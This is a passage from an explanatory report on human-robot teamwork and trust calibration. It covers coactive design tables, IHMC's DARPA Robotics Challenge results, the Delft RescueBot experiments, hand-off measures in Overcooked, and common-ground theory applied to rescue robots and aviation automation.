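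| Step and capacity needed | Robot performs | Rescuer supports | Rescuer performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next room: know where people are likely to be | Yellow: has the map but no witness reports | Yellow: adds the caretaker's tip | Yellow: has the reports but not the state of the scans | Yellow: marks spoiled scans |
| Pass the half-blocked doorway: judge the gap and keep grip | Orange: keeps grip | Orange: judges the gap and steers | Orange: judges the gap and steers | Orange: keeps grip |
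| Scan the room: sense body heat | Yellow: misses people behind insulation | Red | Red: has no heat sensor | – |
| Confirm that an "empty" room is empty: recognize a person in a picture | Red: cannot recognize people | – | Orange: recognizes people but cannot see into the room | Orange: supplies the camera picture |

The last two rows matter most. The robot's scan is unreliable, and the rescuer can't improve it. Only the rescuer can check the result, and doing so requires a picture from the robot.

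The designer can derive specific requirements from the last row. The robot must mark doubtful scans and supply camera pictures of rooms it has reported as empty, at least when the scan was doubtful or the rescuer asks. It must also announce when it is about to leave a room and accept an instruction to stay or go back.

The allocated search did not require pictures of "empty" rooms. That requirement comes from the combination of one member's weakness and the other's strength, so a designer who assigns each function separately can easily miss it.

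The table also shows what the team can do when something breaks. If the heat sensor fails, the robot's camera and the rescuer's eyes can still find people, though more slowly and only those in view. If the rescuer has to leave for ten minutes, the robot can keep choosing and scanning rooms, provided it records the empty ones as unconfirmed. But if the radio link fails at the half-blocked doorway, the team can't get the robot through, because that row is orange for every member. The designer can prepare for this by improving the robot's steering or programming it to turn back and search elsewhere until the link returns.

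The ratings are the weak point because they come from the designer's judgment, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to measure them. A designer who had tested the heat sensor only in clean, open rooms might color it green and then see little reason to include the last row. The designer would then be trusting the sensor too much, and so would the rescuer, whose tablet would show nothing to check.

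### The Robotics Challenge

Coactive design had its best-known trial in 2013, when a team from Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), based its system on the method for the Virtual Robotics Challenge. This was the opening round of a contest that DARPA, the US defense research agency, held to encourage the development of robots for disaster response.

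Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The three tasks were to walk over mud, hills and debris; to connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and to drive a car along a road with obstacles. Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each attempt and a communication delay of at least half a second. DARPA also limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. IHMC's team accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that its robot and operator could cooperate more closely.

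The team's table for picking up the hose led to different decisions at different steps. The operator could spot the hose easily, so the team did not write software to recognize it. An operator who sees everything half a second late can't help a robot keep its balance, so the team put a lot of work into the walking software. Neither the robot nor the operator could place the hand reliably every time, so the team let either do it.

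The team tried to automate grasping by recording a successful grasp as a script, a fixed sequence of actions for the robot to replay. The script often failed, and the table showed why: the robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script had removed the operator's chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each coming action. Any failure still meant abandoning the attempt and writing a new script, so the team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip any action.

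The operator used an average of ten scripts per run across the five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts to verify performance about nine times per run and corrected about seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

Backup control methods also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging an on-screen virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach the position. The remaining 1% controlled individual joints directly, and three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

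IHMC placed first of 26 teams, with 52 of 60 possible points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) third with 34. IHMC's robot still fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's, and the fourth-placed team scored better for speed. Johnson and colleagues attribute their success to recovering from trouble, and the eight rescued scripts support that explanation.

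IHMC came first or second in all three phases of the competition, according to *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017). In the 2015 Finals, which used physical robots, the South Korean team KAIST won by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Carnegie Mellon University. IHMC completed them in 50:26, and Carnegie Mellon's robot, CHIMP, came third in 55:15.

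### Why the placings can't settle it

These results concern team performance, and they can't isolate coactive design's effect even on that, because no second IHMC team built the same robot software without the method. IHMC may have won because it had better programmers, a better walking algorithm or a more skilled operator. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design, and they claim only that their approach makes such results repeatable. Nobody tested that claim by giving the method to other teams.

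The Robot Report describes IHMC's approach in the Finals as a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator could take over when the robot ran into difficulty, and adds that the third-placed team worked in a similar way. One task in the Finals was to cut a marked circle out of a wall with a drill, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* notes that IHMC never missed the target. Matthew Johnson attributed this to the operator's ability to adjust the pattern, size and depth of the cut, and said that rivals who missed probably had a single command for the whole job. The operator's control over the cut is a good example of directability, but Johnson was guessing about the rivals' software.

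The teams' reports of their own errors complicate this account. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected them after the Finals in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that all of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. An undetected software bug helped cause IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day. Robot shape and strategy also made a difference. Machines that combined legs and wheels did well on flat floors. Atkeson's team, like IHMC, used an Atlas but put successful completion ahead of speed, and its robot never fell.

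Atkeson and colleagues report that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels and switch quickly between them, which is consistent with coactive design. But the operators also caused many failures, and Atkeson and colleagues recommend showing them less information and giving them fewer options. They suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. IHMC's 1% of joint commands is a reason to give operators more options than that.

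Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, correlated teams' methods of interaction with their task attempts, times and critical incidents. Balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was one of the features associated with better performance. This supports the general idea behind coactive design, but good engineering teams may simply be better at both balancing the work and building robots.

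The challenge provides even less evidence about complacency. The nine pauses per run are a record of checking behavior, which is more than most competition reports offer, but there was no comparison group. The operator also belonged to the team that had built the system and had watched its scripts fail for months. And because the robot needed help with half of its scripts, the operator was constantly reminded to check it. A harder test would pair a robot that almost never needs help with an operator who didn't build it.

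### Adding willingness and permission

The original table covers what each member is able to do. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024), a later version from Delft University of Technology, also covers whether a member who can do a step is willing and allowed to do it. Catholijn Jonker also worked on the 2014 method.

The designer first divides the job into small tasks. For each task, the designer considers three arrangements: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Each arrangement gets a tick or a cross on each of three questions: whether the performer can do the task, whether the performer will do it, and whether outside factors permit it. A single cross rules the arrangement out. The resulting table shows which divisions of labor remain possible, including those where one member performs the task and the other supports, and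 the designer chooses among them.

In the worked example, a person and a robot make fries. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so the person must chop the potatoes alone, however skilled the robot is. The person doesn't know how to fry and doesn't want to for fear of burns, so the robot does the frying. In the building search, a rescuer might be able to enter the building but have orders to stay out. The robot might be able to rank trapped people for rescue, but the fire service might require a human to make that decision.

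Willingness depends on the role as well as the task. Someone may gladly carry a light box alone and resent a robot's help, but welcome it when the box is heavy. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore rate each arrangement separately.

They evaluated the table in two rounds. Four researchers, interviewed in pairs, tried an early version with 24 cells per task and found it overwhelming, so the team cut it down. A focus group of two firefighters and three researchers then spent 20 minutes using the new version to plan a robot's search of a burning building that firefighters could not enter.

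The group filled in the table and agreed on the result, and four of the five participants said it would help with planning. They also had trouble with its basic terms, especially the roles. For example, they found it hard to decide whether a firefighter steering the robot by remote control is acting jointly with it, or whether one is performing and the other supporting. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing such tasks into smaller ones until the roles become clear. Some participants wanted criteria for choosing among the remaining arrangements, and one said the table would not suit situations that change quickly.

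The evaluation collected nine people's opinions of a planning tool. Nobody operated a robot, so it provides no evidence on stated trust in a machine, checking, failure detection or team performance. The suggestion that sharing the table could lead to appropriate trust among teammates remains a hypothesis.

The simpler table allows only yes or no answers, so it loses the yellow rating for a member who can do the job most of the time, which is the situation in which people become complacent. The heat sensor would get a tick for scanning, and the analysis would no longer show that it can miss people behind insulation. Two participants asked for finer answers, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues say a future version should show how certain each entry is.

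### From dependence to calibrated trust

Advocates of interdependence expect it to improve trust calibration as well as performance. Johnson and Vera, for example, list calibrating trust among the uses of a team's coordination mechanisms. The reasoning is that when people and a machine depend on each other, the people will receive the information they need to judge the machine. This requires several steps, any of which could fail.

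The designer has to find the dependencies and give people the relevant information. IHMC's interface shows that this is possible. Its virtual arm showed the real arm's limits before the operator gave a command, and drift in the image of the hose revealed errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. There is still no comparison between designers who use this method and designers who allocate functions that counts how many of the machine's weaknesses each group makes visible.

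People then have to look at the information. A required dependence more or less guarantees that they will, because the robot waits at the doorway until the rescuer steers. When the dependence is optional, the rescuer can ignore the doubtful scan of the storeroom, send the robot on, and see no immediate ill effect. Many of the failures that complacent people miss are of this kind, so the argument is weakest in the cases that matter most. Eye tracking or a log of what people open would show whether they look.

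Looking has to lead to an accurate judgment of the machine. Working closely with the robot at doorways will teach the rescuer a lot about its tracks but perhaps nothing about its heat sensor. The Berlin experiments on diagnostic aids give reason for concern, because experiencing missed alarms did not lead people to check diagnoses more. Predictability could also do some harm. A robot that behaves the same way in every room is easier to work with, but in the 1993 flight simulation people missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. A robot can behave predictably and still vary in accuracy, so it should also mark its doubtful scans. An experimenter could test this step by comparing people's estimates of the machine's reliability on each task with its actual record.

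Finally, people have to act on their conclusions. A rescuer may know that the storeroom scan is doubtful and still skip the second look because a crew is waiting for directions elsewhere. Evidence for this step would have to show that people check the machine more often when it is more likely to be wrong. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a team's final score can show that.

Johnson and colleagues' competition results are relevant mainly to the first of these steps. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues took a more direct approach by varying interdependence in an experiment and measuring trust. The next section begins to weigh evidence of that kind.

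## Does interdependent work produce better trust and performance than divided roles?

In the most direct experiment so far, people who acted jointly with a robot took its bad advice at least as often as people who worked separately from it, although their stated trust followed the robot's record more closely. Evidence on team performance is mixed. Where interdependent teams did worse, the experimenters had usually made the robot less capable to create the dependence.

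### A robot that forecasts rain

In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues had 80 people search a simulated disaster area with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each person had ten minutes to find eight injured victims, clear obstacles from doorways and carry the victims to a drop zone. Twenty people worked under each of four arrangements. With complete independence, the person and the robot could each do everything alone. With complementary independence, the plainest form of function allocation, only the robot could clear obstacles and only the person could carry victims. With optional interdependence, either could work alone, but acting together was four times as fast. With required interdependence, the person and the robot had to clear every obstacle and carry every victim together.

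The robot also forecast the weather. Heavy rain fell three times, and anyone caught outdoors lost 10 of a possible 36 points and could not move until it stopped. The first and third forecasts were right, but the second wrongly predicted light rain and advised people to keep searching. The robot afterward sent an apology and an explanation. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot after each forecast.

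Verhagen and colleagues reported reliance as a running average over the forecasts so far. The table shows how many people followed each forecast, calculated from those averages.

| Arrangement | Trust after each forecast (scale of 1 to 5) | Followed the first, second (wrong) and third forecast | Correlation between trust and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91, 3.24, 3.69 | 13, 12 and 16 of 20 | 0.42 |
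| Complementary independence | 3.87, 3.31, 3.64 | 16, 15 and 16 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19, 3.13, 3.53 | 13, 15 and 17 of 20 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14, 3.01, 3.73 | 16, 18 and 19 of 20 | 0.69 |

Trust fell after the wrong forecast in all four groups and partly recovered after the next one. In the two groups with joint action, it fell by more than a point, compared with about 0.6 in the others, and ended significantly below its starting level. This looks like better trust calibration, because a robot that has been wrong once in three forecasts deserves less trust than one with no errors yet. The correlations between trust and the share of forecasts that had been right so far (100%, then 50%, then 67%) are consistent with this.

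The reliance figures do not show that interdependent work made people more sceptical. In the required-interdependence group, 18 of 20 people followed the wrong forecast, compared with 12 of 20 who worked independently. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19 across the four groups), and Verhagen and colleagues found no significant effect of interdependence on reliance. Still, if joint action made people properly sceptical, the trend would probably run the other way. The high figures for the third forecast are less worrying, because taking shelter had little downside and people had just seen what the rain could do.

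Participants had no way to check a forecast before the rain arrived, so more care would not have helped them catch the error. The experiment therefore provides evidence about stated trust and reliance, but not about checking or detecting failures.

### How much the correlations can bear

Verhagen and colleagues tested whether each correlation differed from zero, but reported no test of whether the correlations differed from one another. A rough test that treats the 60 trust scores in each group as separate observations puts the gap between required interdependence and complete independence just inside the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.04) and the gap for optional interdependence well outside it (p is about 0.2). The test is only a guide because each person gave three of the scores, so they aren't really separate.

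Everyone also received the forecasts in the same order, with the wrong one always second. It coincided with an unexpected soaking that cost many people ten points, and each rainfall left more floodwater, which slowed everyone down. The experiment therefore can't separate people's response to the robot's accuracy from their response to losing points or being slowed down. Giving the wrong forecast first to some people and last to others would help separate these effects.

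The correlation measures whether people's trust rises and falls with the robot's accuracy, but not calibration, which is whether they trust it too much or too little. Someone who rates the robot 5, 3 and 4 and someone who rates it 3, 1 and 2 both track its accuracy perfectly by this measure, though they can't both trust it the right amount.

The most serious problem is that the robot failed at forecasting the weather, which was outside the joint work. It never dropped a victim or misjudged an obstacle. All four groups received its forecasts in the same form, as chat messages, while the questionnaire asked about the robot in general, including its efficiency and how much people liked working with it. A person who trusted the robot less as a carrier because it had misjudged the weather was arguably generalizing too far.

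Advocates of coactive design expect dependence to improve calibration by informing people about the machine, but here joint action gave nobody any extra information about the forecasts. Verhagen and colleagues speculate that joint action feels riskier and so demands more trust, and that people then learned more from having relied on the wrong forecast. If they're right, calibration improved because people relied on a wrong forecast, which is a poor way to learn about a machine whose first failure could kill someone. They suggest a follow-up in which the machine fails during the action itself, which would be a much better test.

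### When the robot needs help

*The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams* (Kim, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, had already used the same rain task, with the same wrong forecast and apology. Kim compared only the two arrangements without joint action, full independence and divided roles, with 15 people in each, and expected the apology to work better with divided roles. The arrangement made no detectable difference. Average trust started at 3.77 with full independence and 3.78 with divided roles, and the two groups stayed within 0.06 points throughout. Groups this small can hide a real effect, but these averages show no sign of one.

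The independent pairs rescued 97.5% of the victims in an average of 494 seconds, while the pairs with divided roles rescued 82.7% and took 586 seconds, nearly the full ten minutes. Kim attributes this to the time people in the divided pairs spent waiting for the robot to come and clear blocked doorways, sometimes from the far side of the map. The final scores, which included the penalties for getting wet, did not differ significantly.

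Kim also reports that some participants were too busy to notice the forecasts and others happened to be indoors when it rained. The same may have happened in 2024, so the logs may have recorded some people as following or ignoring the robot when they had made no decision about it.

A larger experiment found that interdependence affected trust, performance and awareness. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people each do two searches with a robot. In the low-interdependence search, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop zone. In the high-interdependence search, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone, and had to deliver the victims in a set order. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had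 to ask for help.

High interdependence lowered people's stated trust, their reliance on the robot and the team's performance. It raised their workload from 34.5 to 39.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. But it improved their situation awareness, which the experimenters measured by pausing the task and asking what the robot was doing and what it had found. The robot used one of four communication styles, from near silence to full explanations. With the nearly silent robot, people answered 18% of the questions correctly under low interdependence, about what they would get by guessing, and 56% under high interdependence. With the robot that explained its actions, the figure rose from 47% to 71%.

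This is the most encouraging result in the Delft experiments for anyone who hopes that interdependence keeps people engaged. People who needed the robot seem to have paid it more attention. Greater awareness was also associated with better team performance, more strongly when interdependence was high. Stated trust did not significantly predict performance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because three of the eight questions differed between the two searches. In the high-interdependence search, people had to name the victims the robot could not carry or identify. Those limits never changed, and the robot's requests for help kept reminding people of them.

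The fall in reliance is even harder to interpret. Verhagen and colleagues defined reliance as the share the robot went on to rescue out of the victims the person found first. A robot that can't carry critically injured adults will score lower on this however much people trust it. They acknowledge that the robot's lack of ability may explain the fall in trust, and that the high-interdependence search may have been harder. Earlier studies they cite found that interdependence improved performance and made people feel more positive.

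Both Kim and the 2022 team created dependence by removing abilities from a team member. Such experiments measure the drawbacks of needing help, whereas the case for coactive design rests largely on the benefits to people and machines of being able to give it. Of these conditions, only the optional one from 2024 gave people a new way to help without removing any abilities. It also left trust furthest below its starting point, although the robot was as accurate as in the other groups.

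In a simulation of base defense, 24 people each completed four half-hour trials with either a human or a machine teammate. In some trials the operator directed the teammate as a supervisor would, and in others the two worked from assigned roles. Assigned roles produced better performance on every measure and a lower workload, and teams with a machine performed no differently from teams of two people. The roles may have helped because the operator no longer had to hand out every task. The result favors a teammate over a subordinate, but it does not show how closely teammates should depend on each other, because function allocation also divides roles clearly.

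### More autonomy, no coordination

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, made a software agent steadily more autonomous while giving it almost no means of coordinating with its partner. They expected that as its autonomy increased, people would find the agent less work to manage but harder to follow, so that beyond some point more autonomy would make the team worse.

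Twenty-four students at Delft each played a game in which a person and an agent collect colored blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. At the lowest level of autonomy, the person ordered every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these steps into single commands. At the third, the person could tell the agent to find a color, and the agent chose where to look. At the fourth, the agent did the whole job after one command. At every level it reported only that it had finished a task. (To rank the settings, Johnson and colleagues used Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, the same scale that Bradshaw and others attacked the following year.)

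As the agent's autonomy rose, participants found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow and predict. Both trends were statistically significant. Most participants (63%) thought their team had performed best at the third level of autonomy, where they still held the overall plan, while 17% chose the fourth.

The evidence on performance is much weaker. Average completion time was shortest at an intermediate level, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that the most autonomous setting was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 of 24). That is only two more people than the 18 (75%) expected by chance if the four settings did not really differ.

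At the highest level of autonomy, the agent blocked the person's way into rooms far more often, and the two sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same color. Players lost ten blocks in total, five of them at that level. The agent chose its own blocks without announcing its choice, so one extra message might have prevented many of these errors. The experiment shows that autonomy without coordination causes problems, but it can't show that designing for interdependence fixes them, because no group got that message.

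It also cannot measure complacency, because Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent never to make a mistake in order to rule out failures caused by over-trust. A participant who stopped paying attention to the agent missed only chances to coordinate. Similarly, the robot in the 2022 experiment asked for help when it reached its limits instead of failing.

Later work has not repeated the comparison closely. In 2022, Verhagen and colleagues surveyed studies that used the same block game. Most had examined teams of software agents with no human member, and none had varied how much a person and an agent depended on each other. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, supports the general conclusion. It found that effective teamwork with robots depended more on keeping a meaningful role for the person than on making the robot as independent as possible. Because this pattern comes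 from studies of different tasks, its cause is hard to identify.

### Counting useful hand-offs

Two players can ignore each other even when a task is designed to be interdependent, and their team can still score well if one of them can do most of the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a way to count how often teammates' actions depend on each other.

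The measure of interdependence comes from automated planning, where a program describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before it can happen) and its effects. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates preconditions for the later one. In symbols, add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), where add(*a*) is the set of facts that the first action makes true and pre(*b*) is the set of preconditions of the second. For example, one player puts an onion on a counter, and the other picks it up.

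Some hand-offs are useless, so Biswas and colleagues count a hand-off as constructive only if it meets two conditions. The object must become part of the finished goal, such as an onion that goes into a soup somebody serves. The hand-off must also not be part of a loop that returns the object to the player who gave it away, or to one who has already held it in the same state.

They applied the measure to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using four AI agents that other researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, neither player could make soup alone. In the other, either player could do everything, but passing onions across a counter was more efficient. Thirty-six people took part, five of them in a pilot.

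In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, COLE, the agent with the best average score, earned 76 points with human partners but took part in fewer than two constructive hand-offs per game. Where cooperation was required, it earned 57 points and took part in more than 11 constructive hand-offs per game. Across the human teams, score and constructive hand-offs correlated at 0.81 when cooperation was required but only 0.19 when it was optional. People tried to cooperate in the optional kitchen, but the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of their attempts, depending on the agent.

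So a high score is poor evidence of cooperation when cooperation is optional. The 0.81 is less informative than it looks, because a team that has to pass ingredients to make soup will pass more of them as it makes more soup. The 0.19 doesn't show that cooperation is useless, because these agents offered people so little of it. In preliminary training runs, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive hand-offs as well as soup. The agents made more hand-offs but scored only about as well as before, at least in that kitchen.

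The measure is useful for testing whether an experiment has produced the interdependence it was meant to, but it doesn't measure good judgment. Players don't need to inspect the onions, so a player who accepted everything without looking would score very well. In the building search, a rescuer who sent a crew wherever the robot directed would produce plenty of constructive hand-offs until the robot was wrong.

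### The teams that experiments have covered

Far more experiments exist on "human-AI teams" in general, but Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, give good reasons to be careful about drawing on those experiments here. They collected 53 papers reporting 54 experiments and sorted the teams using categories from the psychology of human teams. Five types appeared at least three times.

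| Type of team | Experiments | Members | How they depend on each other | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | In sequence: usually the AI advises and the person decides | Fixed |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | All members interact at once | Fixed |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Fixed |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable |
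| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All members interact at once | Interchangeable |

The most common type of team is close to the allocated version of the building search. Of the 54 experiments, 42 gave people and machines roles they could not swap, so much of what researchers have learned about "teams" comes from divided roles. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in the largest group is more than a tool, and they doubt that findings from one type of team will apply to teams structured differently.

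None of the experiments used what psychologists call pooled interdependence, where members contribute to a shared result without interacting, so they lack the natural baseline for measuring the effect of interaction. The complete-independence group in the 2024 rain experiment comes close, but Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human AI team", which probably missed the Delft work on "human-machine" and "human-robot" teams. They also gave each experiment a single label for interdependence, which suggests that few of the 54 experiments varied it. One researcher did all the labeling, so some borderline cases could reasonably be labeled differently.

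Hughes and Habli end with a checklist of what future papers should report, which covers who does what, how members depend on each other, who leads, how they communicate and how long the team is meant to last. If more papers reported these details, readers could at least tell which results are relevant to joint action.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would keep the robot's abilities the same and change only how the person's work depends on it. In the building search, every group could use the same robot with an imperfect heat sensor. In the divided groups, the robot would scan and the rescuer would judge the pictures it sent. In the interdependent groups, the rescuer would also use the robot's scans to plan and steer the route.

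The experiment would have to vary information separately from roles. Half of each group would see which scans dust had spoiled and half would not, making four groups. Otherwise, an advantage for the interdependent teams might come entirely from having a better map. The divided groups would also need another task about as demanding as steering, because the 1993 flight simulation showed how much competing work affects monitoring.

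The robot would then have to fail at the task itself, after a long reliable period and without signalling the error. It could mark a blocked corridor as clear, a mistake that a rescuer who steers there would soon discover. It could also report an occupied storeroom as empty, with nothing to reveal the mistake. Both kinds of failure would be useful, but the storeroom error would be the better test because rescuers would find it only if they chose to check.

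The experimenter can measure checking directly by recording whether the rescuer opens the camera picture before accepting that a room is empty. To allow for Moray and Inagaki's objection, the experimenter should set the time a check takes and the error rate in each part of the building. The experimenter then knows the best checking policy in advance and can tell well-calibrated rescuers from those who have merely become suspicious and check everything.

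The experiment should also record how many failures people catch, how quickly they catch them, how often they reject a correct scan and how many victims the team finds. Trust questionnaires would still be worth including, but with separate questions about the robot's driving and its scanning, so that a loss of trust in one isn't mistaken for a loss of trust in the other. A count of constructive hand-offs would show whether the interdependent teams had worked interdependently.

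All this would take more participants than any of the Delft experiments had. Suppose half of the rescuers in the divided teams catch a single late failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% in the interdependent teams, an experimenter would need about 93 people in each group. With 20 per group, as in the rain experiment, the interdependent teams would have to reach about 90% for the same chance of detection. The participants would ideally be working rescuers, or at least people with many hours of practice on the system, because a student who first used the robot half an hour ago has had little time to become complacent.

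If the interdependent teams caught more corridor errors but no more storeroom errors, designers would have a good reason to make people's work depend on a machine's output wherever they can, but they shouldn't expect people to be more careful about the rest. If the teams caught fewer storeroom errors, perhaps because steering took up their attention, joint action would have made the most dangerous failures harder to find.

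## What is common ground, and does it reduce over-trust?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. Suppose the rescuer and the search robot both have the caretaker's tip about the storeroom, but the rescuer can't tell whether the robot received it, and so can't safely rely on the robot having it. Advocates of interdependence expect common ground to reduce over-trust, because a person who can see what information a machine is using can also see when something is missing.

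Experiments partly support the claim that common ground reduces over-trust. People who could see a machine's reasons or its confidence often got better at telling its good advice from its bad. But in one experiment, adding a single detail eliminated the gain, and in nearly all of them the machine had no way to check whether people had understood the information they were given.

### How partners check their understanding

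The idea of common ground comes from research on conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" for the work partners do to make something part of their common ground. Saying something is not enough to ground it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and she then answers no. He didn't succeed in asking the question until she understood it.

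Each contribution therefore has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The listener may not have noticed that the speaker said anything, may have noticed but not heard properly, may have heard but not understood, or may have understood. The partners can move on once both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The criterion is higher when details matter. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

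Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. If speakers only watched for signs of trouble and otherwise assumed that all was well, they would often accept things they had little reason to accept. Positive evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood, or just continued attention. A fitting reply also shows understanding while moving the conversation on, so the partners don't have to confirm each other's confirmations endlessly.

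Complacency involves a similar mistake about evidence, as when a rescuer takes the lack of an alert as proof that a room is empty and checks no further. But grounding establishes whether partners have understood each other, not whether they are right. If the robot wrongly reports that the storeroom is empty and the rescuer confirms the message, grounding has worked, but the rescuer now believes the error. Common ground can reduce over-trust only if it includes the machine's limits, such as which rooms it scanned badly and what its heat sensor misses.

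### What grounding costs

Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to minimize the total effort they spend reaching an understanding. The method that takes the least effort depends on the medium. They list eight properties a medium may have, and the table applies them to the rescuer and the robot. The last column is invented for the example.

| Property | What it means | Rescuer and robot sharing a map |
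|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners are in the same surroundings | No: the rescuer is outside |
| Visibility | Partners can see each other | No: the rescuer sees only what the robot's camera sees |
| Audibility | Partners communicate by speaking | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives about when the sender produces it | Yes, while the radio link holds |
| Simultaneity | Both can send at once | Yes |
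| Sequentiality | Messages and replies stay in order | No: other marks may appear before a reply |
| Reviewability | The receiver can look back at a message | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can correct a message before sending it | Yes |

Face-to-face conversation has only the first six properties, and letters have only the last two. When a medium lacks a property, some ways of grounding take more effort. The speaker has to plan and produce a message, the listener has to receive and understand it, and both have to deal with delays, interruptions and mistakes. Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Someone writing a letter can polish each sentence because nobody is waiting for it, whereas someone on the telephone has to use a rougher sentence and repair it afterward. Even an "okay", which takes almost no effort face to face, may interrupt the other person in a typed chat.

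These costs help predict where the rescue team will run into trouble. A rescuer typing in gloves may report two people on the third floor but leave out the storeroom. Confirmations also take time and attention, so the rescuer is likely to drop them when other work piles up, which is also when people tend to stop checking machines. Human teams have similar problems. Convertino (2011) notes that emergency management groups often work apart, sometimes without having met, and that people who lose a common setting have to work harder to clear up ambiguity.

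The theory fits some kinds of work better than others. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in using it to analyze a recording of abdominal surgery performed with a camera inside the patient. In a search, as in surgery, people coordinate partly through their actions. The robot's turn toward the right door may be better evidence that it has processed an instruction than any message on the tablet.

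### The agreement behind joint activity

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this work from conversation to teamwork in general. They set two conditions for joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are only working in parallel.

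Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do what coordination requires. They illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and give up a complicated shortcut. Each must tell the other before abandoning the convoy. If a friend arranged the convoy and the drivers never confirmed it with each other, Alice might see Bob take a wrong turn and conclude that he now knows the way.

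The partners also need to predict and redirect each other, and coactive design later turned both needs into requirements for machines. Prediction depends on common ground, which Klein and colleagues trace to three sources: what the partners knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and what they can see of the current situation. In the search, these might be the fire service's procedures, the list of rooms already scanned, and the robot's position on the map.

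Common ground weakens during the work because partners see different data, have different workloads and interpret events differently. Team members therefore have to keep repairing it by reminding each other of things, updating anyone who was busy elsewhere, and watching for signs that somebody has misunderstood. They don't all need to know the same things. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a National Academies chapter, reports criticism of the view that good teams share a single mental model. In a large team spread over a wide area, each member can have only part of the picture, so the team depends on how well its members coordinate those parts.

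### When nobody notices the breakdown

Klein and colleagues describe a failure that recurs in many kinds of teamwork. One partner wrongly believes that another knows something. The second partner doesn't know that the information is needed, so doesn't ask for it, and the first takes the lack of a question as confirmation. The first partner then interprets everything the second does in light of this mistake, until something happens that makes no sense.

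In one case, an airline dispatcher rerouted a flight from Dallas to Miami around a line of thunderstorms, and the captain and the first air traffic control center agreed. The next control center, which lacked full weather data, put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher had about 30 other planes to look after and thought the matter was closed. The storms then trapped the plane, which circled until it ran low on fuel and then flew through the bad weather.

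Automation can produce the same breakdown. Klein and colleagues take this example from a simulator study that Nadine Sarter and David Woods published in 2000:

1. A pilot receives instructions for landing on the left-hand runway, with altitude limits at several points on the way down, and enters them in the flight computer.
2. Equipment fails, and a controller assigns the right-hand runway instead. The altitude limits still apply.
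3. The pilot enters the new runway. The computer accepts it and deletes the limits.
4. Two indications disappear from the display. There is no other sign of the change.
5. The pilot assumes that the limits are still in the computer, as they would be in the mind of a human colleague.
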